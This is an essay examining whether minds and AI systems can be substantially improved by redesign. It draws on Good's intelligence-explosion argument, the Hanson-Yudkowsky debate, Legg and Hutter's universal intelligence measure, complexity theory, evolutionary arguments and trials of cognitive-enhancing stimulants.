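# Can intelligence be substantially improved by redesign?

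## What the improvability claim says and where it came from

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves the design of AI, the improved AI does the same, and so on. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that this process could make machines far more capable than humans, perhaps quickly. Their forecasts depend on the improvability claim, which is that much better ways of thinking exist than those brains and programs now use, and that someone or something can find them. If the claim is false, an AI working on its own design will soon run out of improvements it can make.

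A redesign here is a deliberate change to how a mind or program works, whether in its algorithm, training or hardware. Running more of the same system is not a redesign, even when it gives better results.

### Good's argument and the premise inside it

The classic argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

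Read strictly, the argument proves less than that. The definition implies that the machine is a better designer than any person, but not that a machine much better than itself is possible. An engineer of superhuman skill would build better steam engines than anyone alive, but none of them would beat the limit that thermodynamics sets. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it could probably improve on their work at least once, unless they happened to find the best design at the first attempt. But an explosion requires a long run of improvements, each large enough to offset the work of finding the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Good's explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if some other input to research runs short.

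Good was aware of the gap. His first version, Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, simply stated that an explosion "will clearly occur" once a good enough machine sets to work on a better one. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, allowed that there might be a "ceiling" to machine intelligence, in which case machines would be very useful for retrieving information and translating languages, but gifted people would find the music they wrote uninspired. He thought it "odds on" that the ceiling does not exist. In an endnote he asked why people are not much more intelligent. He suggested that a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise, but he preferred a more mundane explanation, that neurons may already be as small as electrical noise permits and heads as large as a body can carry, and neither limit applies to a machine.

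He only guessed at the cost of reaching ultraintelligence. In 1962 he supposed that the main hurdle was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, that one with a human baby's would cost many times more, and that a "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than that. In 1965 he thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine could be built for twice the price of one with ordinary human ability. He gave no calculation for either guess, and in 1962 he also predicted that the whole development would happen in 1978, so neither guess deserves much weight.

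### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

According to *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007), self-improvement was among the topics proposed for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the founding event of AI as a field. Attempts over the next half century consistently failed, and the belief that a program could go on improving itself indefinitely had come to be called the "bootstrap fallacy".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and a founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did the most to revive the idea. In a 1999 mailing-list post, he took credit for the term "seed AI", meaning an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Cunningham and colleagues credit him with popularising, and plausibly coining, "recursive self-improvement" in essays of 2001 and 2008. He was more careful about growth rates than his reputation suggests. In a 2002 mailing-list post, he distinguished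 "weak" self-improvement, where an outside process of constant power does the improving, from the strong kind, where the improved mind takes over that work. Past growth was all of the weak kind, and he concluded that it guarantees no minimum pace for the early stages of a self-rewriting AI and sets no maximum for the later ones.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned this into a question about investment. A mind can spend its thinking on making minds larger, faster or better designed, and the return on this cognitive reinvestment is the extra thinking ability it gets back. He compared the process to a nuclear pile, where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction grows by itself if k is above one and dies out if k is below one. The first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled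 every two minutes. That was slow enough to control only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late. If all of them had been released immediately, the same k would have doubled output every tenth of a second. So the speed of growth depends on how long each round of reinvestment takes as well as on its return. An AI that improves by rewriting its software has shorter rounds than one that must wait for a new chip factory.

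He sketched three cases: a "fizzle" (k below one), steady economic growth sped up by machine labour (k just above one), and an explosion (k well above one, with short rounds). He thought the explosion most likely. His reasons included an argument from human ancestors, the many errors psychologists have found in human reasoning, and limits such as most people's inability to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He called these shortcomings "visible headroom". They are decent evidence that brains are not the best possible devices for arithmetic or formal logic, as pocket calculators confirm. They are much weaker evidence of how far brains fall short at science or engineering, and no evidence of what doing better would take.

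### Insight or accumulated content

Late in 2008 Yudkowsky debated these matters with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a live debate the two held in 2011. Both men expected machine intelligence to change the world. They disagreed largely about whether a single project could leap from obscurity to dominance, which Hanson rated at under 1% and Yudkowsky at over 10%. That question is separate from improvability, since a whole industry could share the gains from better designs, but arguing about it led them back to a disagreement about what makes minds better.

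Hanson distinguished a system's content, its many small modular features, from its architecture, the few features on which everything else depends. He thought AIs would improve mostly by accumulating content, which many developers can build and trade. He also considered a hypothetical series of twenty deep architectural insights, each making a system twice as effective. Together they would make it about a million times as effective, which he still thought nowhere near enough for one project to overtake everyone else. He saw no such series in AI research, only "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts". He argued that studies of innovation supported his view, because they find that most of the value comes from many small improvements. As for the catalogue of human errors, he said that any mind has to balance accuracy against speed and use of resources, and it was not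 clear to him that people suffer greatly from their biases in ordinary decisions.

Hanson and Yudkowsky even interpreted the same program in opposite ways. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, worked by rules of thumb and could revise them, including the rules for finding new rules. It improved for a while and then stopped finding useful changes. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, by which he meant knowledge of a problem's structure that lets a designer skip most of the search. Lenat concluded that programs learn slowly because they know so little, and started Cyc, an enormous collection of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible. Yudkowsky thought the facts in Cyc were hardly knowledge at all, because a trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up cards for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" without the chimpanzee knowing what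 the capital of France is.

Later history has not clearly settled the dispute. Cyc did not grow into a general AI. Language models got much further, and they took in vast amounts of content, as Hanson would have expected. But they learned it from text with a fairly simple architecture, and a method that can absorb that much content is itself a result of design.

### Existence, cost and value

In one exchange, Hanson remarked that anyone counting on future insights has to ask how often insights come. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist and whether anyone is likely to find them in reasonable time are "very different questions". He was right, and a third separate question is whether a better design, once found, would make much difference to real tasks. People often argue for an answer to one of these questions and claim to have answered the others too.

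How much a program can be improved does not determine how long the improvement takes. Suppose a program could become a million times more efficient, which is about twenty doublings. The program does its own research, and each doubling of its efficiency doubles the speed of that research. The first doubling takes a year. If each further doubling needs three times as much research as the one before, the second takes a year and a half, the third two and a quarter, and the twentieth about 2,200 years, for a total of about 6,600 years. If each further doubling needs only one and a half times as much research as the one before, all twenty take just under four years.

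AI's current position on this scale is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual effect is around 9% and rising. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* raises a simpler worry, that if finding an improvement costs more than it returns, a rational machine would leave its own intelligence alone and buy something more useful, such as better sensors.

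New designs may have little value even if they are plentiful and easy to produce. In the fizzle scenario that Yudkowsky described, engineers build an AI equal to John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the last century. It achieves less than he did because the easy discoveries have already been made, and millions of copies get only a little further than one. Cunningham and colleagues model a milder possibility in which improvement stays narrow, with AI systems getting ever better at optimising AI research benchmarks but hardly improving at the wider range of work that people pay for.

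### Ways of being better, and how to count them

A mind can improve by running faster, running as more copies, gaining memory, needing less data or experience to reach a given skill (sample efficiency), or reasoning better. Only some of these improvements require a redesign.

A new kind of chip is a redesign, and so is an algorithm that reaches the same answer in fewer steps. Renting more of the same chips is not, though it may make a program faster. Running extra copies of a program is the clearest case of adding more of the same, and the copies can help less than their number suggests. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won an internet chess game against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that human minds combine poorly, though he later noted that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum, which weakens the evidence considerably.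 A method that let copies pass skills directly to one another would count as a redesign.

Storage is easier to provide than recall. Good estimated that nobody learns more than ten million statements in a lifetime and that a 1960s computer could already store that many, but he found human recall nearly magical. Adding storage leaves the design unchanged, while a better way of finding things in it is a redesign. A gain in sample efficiency usually means a changed algorithm or changed training. Better reasoning is harder to attribute to redesign, because a larger version of an unchanged program often reasons better too. To credit the design, one has to hold computation and data fixed and measure the remaining gain. Modest gains of several kinds may also add up. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, expect diminishing returns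 in hardware, learning, code and goals, but still think the combined gains could amount to a mild superintelligence without any recursion.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying 3.1 by 2.7. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a million FLOP is three orders of magnitude more than a thousand.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so a method that needs half the computation is twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues report that by 2026, better algorithms could match the text-prediction accuracy of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with 1/700 of the training computation. Yudkowsky gives an older example from chess, comparing Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, with Deep Rybka 3, a later program for ordinary computers. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion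 FLOP per second, while Rybka reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. These figures leave out the work done by Deep Blue's special chess chips.

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a laboratory buys ten times as much computation as it had before and finds an algorithm that needs a fifth as much to get the same result, it has fifty times as much effective compute.

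### Near-optimal under which constraint

A design is near-optimal when the given constraints leave little room to improve it, so the term has meaning only once the constraints are named. A heat engine that turns 38% of its heat into work is near-optimal if it runs between 500 and 300 kelvin, where the theoretical limit is 40%. If a hotter burner raises the upper temperature to 1,500 kelvin, the limit is 80% and 38% is poor. Likewise, a brain might be close to the best that neurons can do on 20 watts, but that would tell us little about what a data centre could do. For minds, the constraints to name are the hardware, the available data and the task.

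A near-optimal design is also easy to confuse with a local optimum, which no small change improves although a quite different design might be far better. Hanson compared a mind to New York. The city's layout dates largely from the days of horses and typewriters, and a city planned afresh for modern technology might well work better. But New York's parts have adapted to one another in ways that nobody fully understands, so a planner starting from nothing would get many details wrong. Hanson expected minds, like cities, to improve best by gradual steps. If he is right, a far better design could exist but take a very long time to reach.

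## What mathematics says about a best possible mind

### A formula for intelligence

Whether a best possible mind exists depends on how one scores minds. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a score meant to cover every kind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned it into a formula:

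Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is any computable rule that responds to actions with observations and rewards. One example is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, capped at 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The agent's score, Υ, is the sum of its weighted expected rewards across all environments.

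Legg and Hutter needed a weighting because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. They chose one that favours simpler environments because they consider Occam's razor part of intelligence. Most people, for example, continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The score also rewards breadth. Deep Blue played superb chess, but it would score below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, because the crude program can pick up simple patterns in almost any environment.

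The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000. At every step it considers all the computable environments that fit its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward over all possible futures. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every input. For the same reason, building a practical test from the score is not straightforward, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

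Legg and Hutter's formula does not account for the time or memory a mind uses. AIXI's score is therefore an upper limit for minds with unlimited computation, and the formula cannot be used to judge whether a brain or a program is near-optimal for its hardware.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in or, more formally, on the reference machine that runs it. The choice of machine hardly matters for measuring complexity. A translator of fixed length converts programs for one machine into programs for another, so K changes by no more than the translator's length. Prediction is similarly robust to the choice. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice can matter enormously for an agent that has to act.

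The construction starts with any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, and an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives no reward after the agent departs from it. The reference machine is then chosen to give this environment almost all of the weight. An AIXI built on that machine will follow the policy as long as it expects to earn some small minimum reward by doing so. It never learns that departing would have been harmless, because the rigged environment and the normal one look identical to an agent that follows the policy. If the policy is to get only every third digit of a binary sequence right, AIXI will do that, which is worse than random guessing would do on average.

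On an ordinary reference machine, an AIXI of this kind can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. Requiring a short translator between the reference machine and a standard one would not always exclude rigged machines. If the policy reliably earns at least a thousandth of the maximum reward, the rigged machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run ordinary programs, and someone still has to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

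More exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it seems, and acts for a while as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter point out that the known method whose guarantee holds on every reference machine requires the agent to take actions that it rates as very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can even meet the guarantee by entering a trap where nothing it does makes any difference.

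Each reference machine has a highest score, but no theorem singles out one machine, so the idea of one objective ceiling for all minds fails. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weighting. These problems seem to have limited practical effect only if we can roughly agree on which tasks count, and usually we can. Nobody has reason to believe in a world that punishes one arbitrary action forever. The result does support the need to name the tasks before calling any mind near-optimal.

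### No free lunch

Leike and Hutter also proved that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one, because for any policy, some environment rewards exactly what it does. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s, show that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average on cases they have not yet seen, and so do all search methods.

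Suppose a learner sees the digits 0101010 and has to guess the eighth. Two of the 256 possible strings of eight binary digits begin this way, one ending in 1 and the other in 0. If all 256 are equally likely, a learner that continues the pattern will be right half the time, and so will one that always breaks it. The same is true of search. Averaged over all possible landscapes, a climber who always heads uphill finds no higher ground than one who always heads downhill, if both examine the same number of new places.

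Some people take this to show that general intelligence is impossible. If no method beats any other across all problems, every mind is a specialist, and an AI that redesigned itself to do better at some problems would have to do worse at others.

The theorems are correct, but they apply to a world in which almost every problem is patternless. Fewer than one in 500,000 long strings of digits can be shortened by even 20 bits, because there are too few short programs to describe the rest. Ordinary compression software, by contrast, easily halves the length of an English book. The problems people face come from a world with a great deal of structure. A mind that exploits this structure will do better on them than one that ignores it, though it may well do worse on patternless problems, which nobody needs solved.

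The no-free-lunch theorems still imply that a design's advantage comes from its fit with the problems it meets. To gain an advantage, a redesign has to build in something true about the world or make such truths easier to learn. The theorems don't settle the empirical question of how much better a design could fit our world than brains or current programs do.

### Fastest programs and finite machines

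Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some tasks have no fastest program. His speedup theorem holds for any computable rate of improvement. If the rate is exponential, for example, there is a function such that, for every program that computes it, another program computes it exponentially faster on all but finitely many inputs. Where the first program takes 2^t steps, the second takes t or fewer. A third program is exponentially faster than the second, and so on without end.

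If thinking were like this, there would be no best mind, because a better one would always be possible. But Blum constructed his functions for the proof, and they are not much like any task a person would want done. In 1971 he also showed that no general procedure can take a program for a function and produce one that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs, even where such a program certainly exists.

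Other theorists found methods that are optimal in a technical sense but useless in practice. Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, works on any problem whose answers a computer can check. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives each program of L bits a 2^(−L) share of the time, and checks their outputs. If some program of L bits solves the problem in t steps, the search takes roughly 2^L × t steps. The factor 2^L stays the same however large the problem grows, and the theory conventionally ignores constant factors, so no method counts as faster. But for a 1,000-bit program, about as long as 125 letters of text, that factor is about 10^301.

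Hutter got the factor down to 5 in 2002. His algorithm searches through proofs for programs that are provably correct and provably fast, and spends most of its time running the best one found so far. The guarantee covers only comparisons with programs that have such proofs, and the algorithm also needs a one-off amount of extra computing time that roughly doubles with every extra bit in the length of the proof. For any interesting problem, this extra time would be longer than the life of the universe. Adopting either method today would not make an AI better at anything.

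Any given machine has a limit. A phone with 8 gigabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of different contents, 2^(64 billion), which has about 19 billion digits. So on any test with a definite score, at least one of the possible programs does as well as any program on that phone can. Even Blum's endless series ends on the phone, because its programs eventually become too long for the memory. But the best program could be 2% better than the one now running or a trillion times better. More hardware raises the limit, subject to physical limits such as Landauer's on the energy needed to erase a bit.

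### Hard problems as a ceiling

Computational complexity theory might seem to offer a more informative limit. It studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. Theorists call a method efficient if the work grows as a polynomial, such as n², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, such as 2^n. Many useful problems are NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for any one of them would give efficient methods for every problem whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. Most experts think that no efficient methods exist for NP-hard problems, but this question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

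With a method that takes 2^n steps to find the shortest route through n cities, a computer that is a million times faster can handle only about 20 more cities in the same time. If thinking consists largely of problems like this, a vastly better mind would achieve only slightly more.

The writer Ramez Naam applied this to self-improvement. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only 1.41 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as itself. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, replies that this cannot be right as stated, because the AI could match its own intelligence by copying itself. On a more charitable reading, Naam means that each further gain requires more computation. That may well be true, but it would stop improvement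 only if the supply of computation stayed fixed.

The wider argument holds only if important tasks are hard in the theorists' sense, this hardness keeps the best agent only slightly ahead of the rest, and a slight lead brings only slight rewards. Gwern thinks each of these premises is doubtful or false.

Hardness results are mostly about finding exact answers in the worst case, and people usually need neither exact answers nor worst-case guarantees. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. People can also change the problem, for example by marking a warehouse floor so that a robot that sees poorly can follow the markings. Two programs whose work grows at the same rate can still differ in speed by orders of magnitude, because the theory leaves out constant factors, which depend on the code and the chips.

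As for rewards, Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak chess rating of 2,882 with Komodo, a 2016 chess program rated at 3,358. The rating formula gives Komodo about 94% of the points in a single game. If every game had a winner, Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Chess has many draws, so the second figure is only illustrative, but contests do magnify small advantages. Gwern likewise argues that because delivery companies' profit margins are a few percent of revenue, a company that cut the last 1–2% of waste from its planning would have a major advantage over its rivals.

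I find these replies convincing against the claim that hardness keeps AI close to human ability.

They do less to show that a much better mind would gain much. Someone within 0.05% of the shortest tour has almost nothing to gain from a better algorithm. When one delivery company wins customers from another, most of its gain is the other's loss, and the total cost of deliveries falls by only a percent or two.

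A proof that a problem is hard is decent evidence that any brain or machine will need a lot of computation to solve large cases exactly. *10 quick takes about AGI* therefore goes further than Gwern, and too far, in claiming that complexity theory has nothing practical to offer on the bounds of AI or human ability.

### Two results of October 2026

Gwern also noted that some supposed barriers are only conjectures, which might turn out to be false. In October 2026 several of them did.

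The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of work had produced only gains smaller than any power of n. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. This disproves what many theorists had come to assume, that no method could improve on n² by a power of n. They had used that assumption to argue that other problems were hard too.

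For a list of n numbers, the new method saves a factor of n^0.0008, which is about 1.017 when n is a billion. The textbook method was not optimal, but the gain at that size is under 2%, even without counting the constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous". Ignoring those constants, the list would need about 10^376 numbers before the new method was twice as fast, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Alman and Vassilevska Williams expect that others can improve the exponent, and they left out slightly better versions because these were much more complicated.

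The way the result was found is more encouraging for redesign than the size of the improvement. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the algorithm by modifying Don Coppersmith's 1982 method for multiplying matrices so that it skips the steps that lead only to unwanted entries of the product. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other matrix methods and failed. The main ingredients had thus been available for more than forty years, while many able people were looking for this kind of improvement. Long failure to beat a method is therefore weaker evidence that the method is optimal than many theorists had supposed.

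A second barrier fell later that month. The 3-SAT problem asks whether a list of conditions can all hold together, where each condition requires at least one of three simple statements to be true. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic that 3-SAT does not need exponential time. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof within about a month.

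Here too the practical gain is doubtful. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the new running time as roughly 2 to the power of n log log n / √(log n), with a constant factor in the exponent. If that constant were one and the logarithms were to base two, the new method would be faster than a simple method from 1985 only above about 10^25 variables. Fortnow adds that it gives no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

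The other main result, on the Unique Games Conjecture, went the opposite way. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles in which each constraint links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If all the constraints can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by trying each value for one variable and working out the rest. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all the constraints can hold from those in which almost none can. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture, roughly, as the claim that such problems can be extremely hard even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation.

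On 6 October OpenAI released a proof with consequences for a whole range of optimisation problems. Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that it makes doing even slightly better than one standard technique NP-hard for these problems. One of them is Max-Cut, where the goal is to divide a network into two groups so that the division cuts as many links as possible. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an efficient method that, averaged over its random choices, always cuts at least about 0.878 of the maximum. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue of the company's results, also lists a direct proof that any better guarantee is NP-hard, so an efficient method that guaranteed 0.88 would show that P equals NP.

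The n² method for 3SUM, which many had thought optimal, can be improved, but only by an amount too small to notice. Unless P equals NP, no efficient method can improve on the 1995 guarantee of 0.878 for Max-Cut. That limit would hold for an ordinary computer of any design, and for a brain if brains compute nothing that such computers cannot. But it applies only to what a method can guarantee for every network. A method with no guarantee may do much better than 0.878 on the networks engineers meet in practice, and a better mind might find such a method.

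Proving a limit of this kind requires specifying exactly which inputs count, what success is and what resources each step uses. Nobody can do that for diagnosing a patient or choosing a research project. Sometimes a calculation about a single case is more useful than a general theorem. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, but researchers know that the world tour could be shortened by less than 0.05%, because they calculated a length that no tour of those cities could beat. Most ordinary work has no such bound, and the best available evidence about the room for improvement comes from comparing existing minds.

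## Evolution and human differences as evidence

### Why people are not smarter already

Natural selection has acted on brains for more than 500 million years. A better mind should help an animal find food, escape predators and outwit rivals, so any mutation that improved thinking without serious drawbacks ought to have spread. By this argument, most of the improvements people still lack either do not work or have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, and human brains are near-optimal for human bodies.

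Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned this suspicion into a test for drugs and other ways of enhancing people in *The Wisdom of Nature*. The test, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge, is to explain why, if a change would be an improvement, we have not already evolved to be that way. A proposal with no good explanation probably has a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of explanation.

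One reason evolution may have left room for improvement is that the trade-offs have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, or about 60% in newborns. A brain that needed more fuel could be fatal to people who often went hungry, but it would be a minor expense for people with supermarkets. The birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head, and caesarean sections have partly removed that limit. Evolution may therefore have rejected larger or hungrier brains for reasons that no longer apply.

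Another answer is that selection favors traits that leave more surviving descendants, which is not the main thing people value. Hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten. More mathematical talent might have led people to have fewer children, and might still, but many people would want it anyway. Bostrom and Sandberg add that anyone who gives this answer should be able to say how the change would reduce fitness. If they can't, the loss of fitness could come from something serious, such as a disease.

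The last answer is that evolution could not make the change. Cells cannot build silicon chips, however useful they would have been. Evolution also cannot reverse an early design choice if every intermediate step makes things worse, whereas an engineer could start again from a better plan. In all vertebrate eyes, for example, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which creates a blind spot that octopus eyes do not have.

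Evolution is also slow. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one in 10,000 copies of a gene to half of them. Yudkowsky puts the chance that a new beneficial mutation takes over a population at twice its fitness advantage, so one with a 0.1% advantage disappears 499 times out of 500.

The challenge is a good reason to doubt that any simple adjustment to the human brain will make people much smarter. It is a much weaker argument against improving machines, because childbirth does not limit the size of a data centre and the risk of famine does not limit its energy use. Its owners also choose what it is for, and engineers can build it from materials that no cell can make.

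### What cognitive gains cost

A few simple changes seem to improve animal minds. In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and colleagues engineered mice to make more of one part of the NMDA receptor, a protein that helps strengthen connections between neurons. The mice learned faster and remembered longer. Later experiments found that they were also more sensitive to lasting pain, which may be one reason wild mice do not have such a simple improvement to memory.

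More of a useful ability can even make performance worse. Suppose someone picking berries has gathered 1 − e^(−0.6t) of a bush's fruit after t minutes, and walking to the next bush takes five minutes. She gathers the most fruit per hour if she leaves each bush after 2.9 minutes, with 83% of its berries. If she stays for ten minutes, she picks almost all the berries on each bush but gathers 36% less fruit per hour. Many mental tasks similarly involve deciding when to drop one approach and try another. A drug that prolongs concentration should help people who give up too early and harm people whose timing is already right.

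Improving one ability can also weaken another. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevsky, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevsky had trouble recognising faces because he remembered every change of expression as a different pattern. People with a large working memory, which holds information in mind during a task, are less likely to hear their own name in a conversation they are ignoring. These are real drawbacks, but a single case like Shereshevsky's is weak evidence, and missing one's name is minor compared with the benefit of better concentration.

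Test scores also provide strong evidence against a general trade-off between mental abilities. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Vocabulary and spatial reasoning, for example, are positively correlated, whereas the correlation would be negative if strength in one usually required weakness in the other.

Even if evolution had tuned the brain perfectly for fitness, people could still improve it by their own standards. If fitness peaks smoothly, small changes in any direction from the peak barely reduce it. People who want slightly more concentration than evolution produced could therefore have it with almost no loss of fitness. Larger changes would reduce fitness disproportionately more.

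### Stimulant drugs in healthy people

Many students and employees take prescription stimulants hoping to think better. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared these drugs with a placebo in people who were not short of sleep. Modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, raised test scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, raised them by 0.21, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 58th. Its largest effects were on recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42), and it had no detectable effect on switching between tasks.

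Roberts and colleagues conclude that a third drug, d-amphetamine, produces no improvement. But their average estimate for it is also 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.47, so the studies do not show that it works less well than methylphenidate. The averages for all three drugs may be too high, because 22 other papers lacked usable data and many of them reported no effect.

Results on difficult tasks are less encouraging. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 adults the knapsack problem, an NP-hard task in which a player chooses items of different weights and values to get the most value under a weight limit. Each person tried it on each of the three drugs and on a placebo, in sessions at least a week apart. They spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt with methylphenidate than with the placebo. They also moved more items on methylphenidate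 and d-amphetamine, but each move added less value on all three drugs. They found the best solution about half the time with or without drugs, and the average value of their knapsacks was slightly lower on the drugs.

Bowman and colleagues also found that people who gained more than average per move on the placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs. This roughly fits the berry-picking example, since a drug should do most harm to those who already allocate their effort well. However, people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on d-amphetamine, although the two drugs act on the brain in similar ways. This is hard to explain and makes the results for individuals less convincing.

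*Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025) reports an experiment in which 75 students studied four short texts and took an exam the next day. One group took methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took only placebos. Their average grades were 6.6, 7.0 and 6.4 out of 10, and the differences were not statistically significant. The title overstates the result, because the students who took the drug before the exam scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than the placebo group, and the trial was too small to distinguish a difference of that size from chance.

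It is also uncertain whether improving some abilities weakens others. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, a pilot trial of methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine in men, found a few modest gains and no losses in other abilities.

The trials suggest small gains on some simple tests and little or no gain on complex work. One would expect this from Bostrom and Sandberg's challenge, because the drugs mostly change the levels of chemicals that the brain already makes, and evolution could easily have adjusted those levels. The drugs' small effects are therefore little evidence about changes that evolution could not make.

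### The growth of hominid brains

Fossils offer evidence on whether better thinking kept increasing fitness as brains improved. Yudkowsky reasons that, because the body has a limited supply of energy, a little extra should add about as much fitness in the brain as in the immune system. Otherwise, selection would move energy to whichever added more. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking would add little fitness, the brain should shrink and save the energy, just as a household with enough light spends less on lighting after it buys efficient bulbs.

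Brains in the human line grew and are now three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that better brain algorithms raised the return on extra brain tissue. He adds that the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each improvement had been far harder to find than the one before, progress should have slowed. He also rejects the idea that steady gains in ability always need exponentially more hardware, because human intelligence needed only a fourfold increase in brain size.

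Newer fossil work supports the pattern, though not necessarily his explanation. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed the brain volumes of 285 fossil individuals spanning about seven million years. Relative to body size, brains grew gradually within species, and faster in more recent species. Püschel and colleagues suggest that selection for larger brains was stronger in some species and periods than in others. If selection became stronger, brain growth could have accelerated even while each improvement brought a smaller gain in ability.

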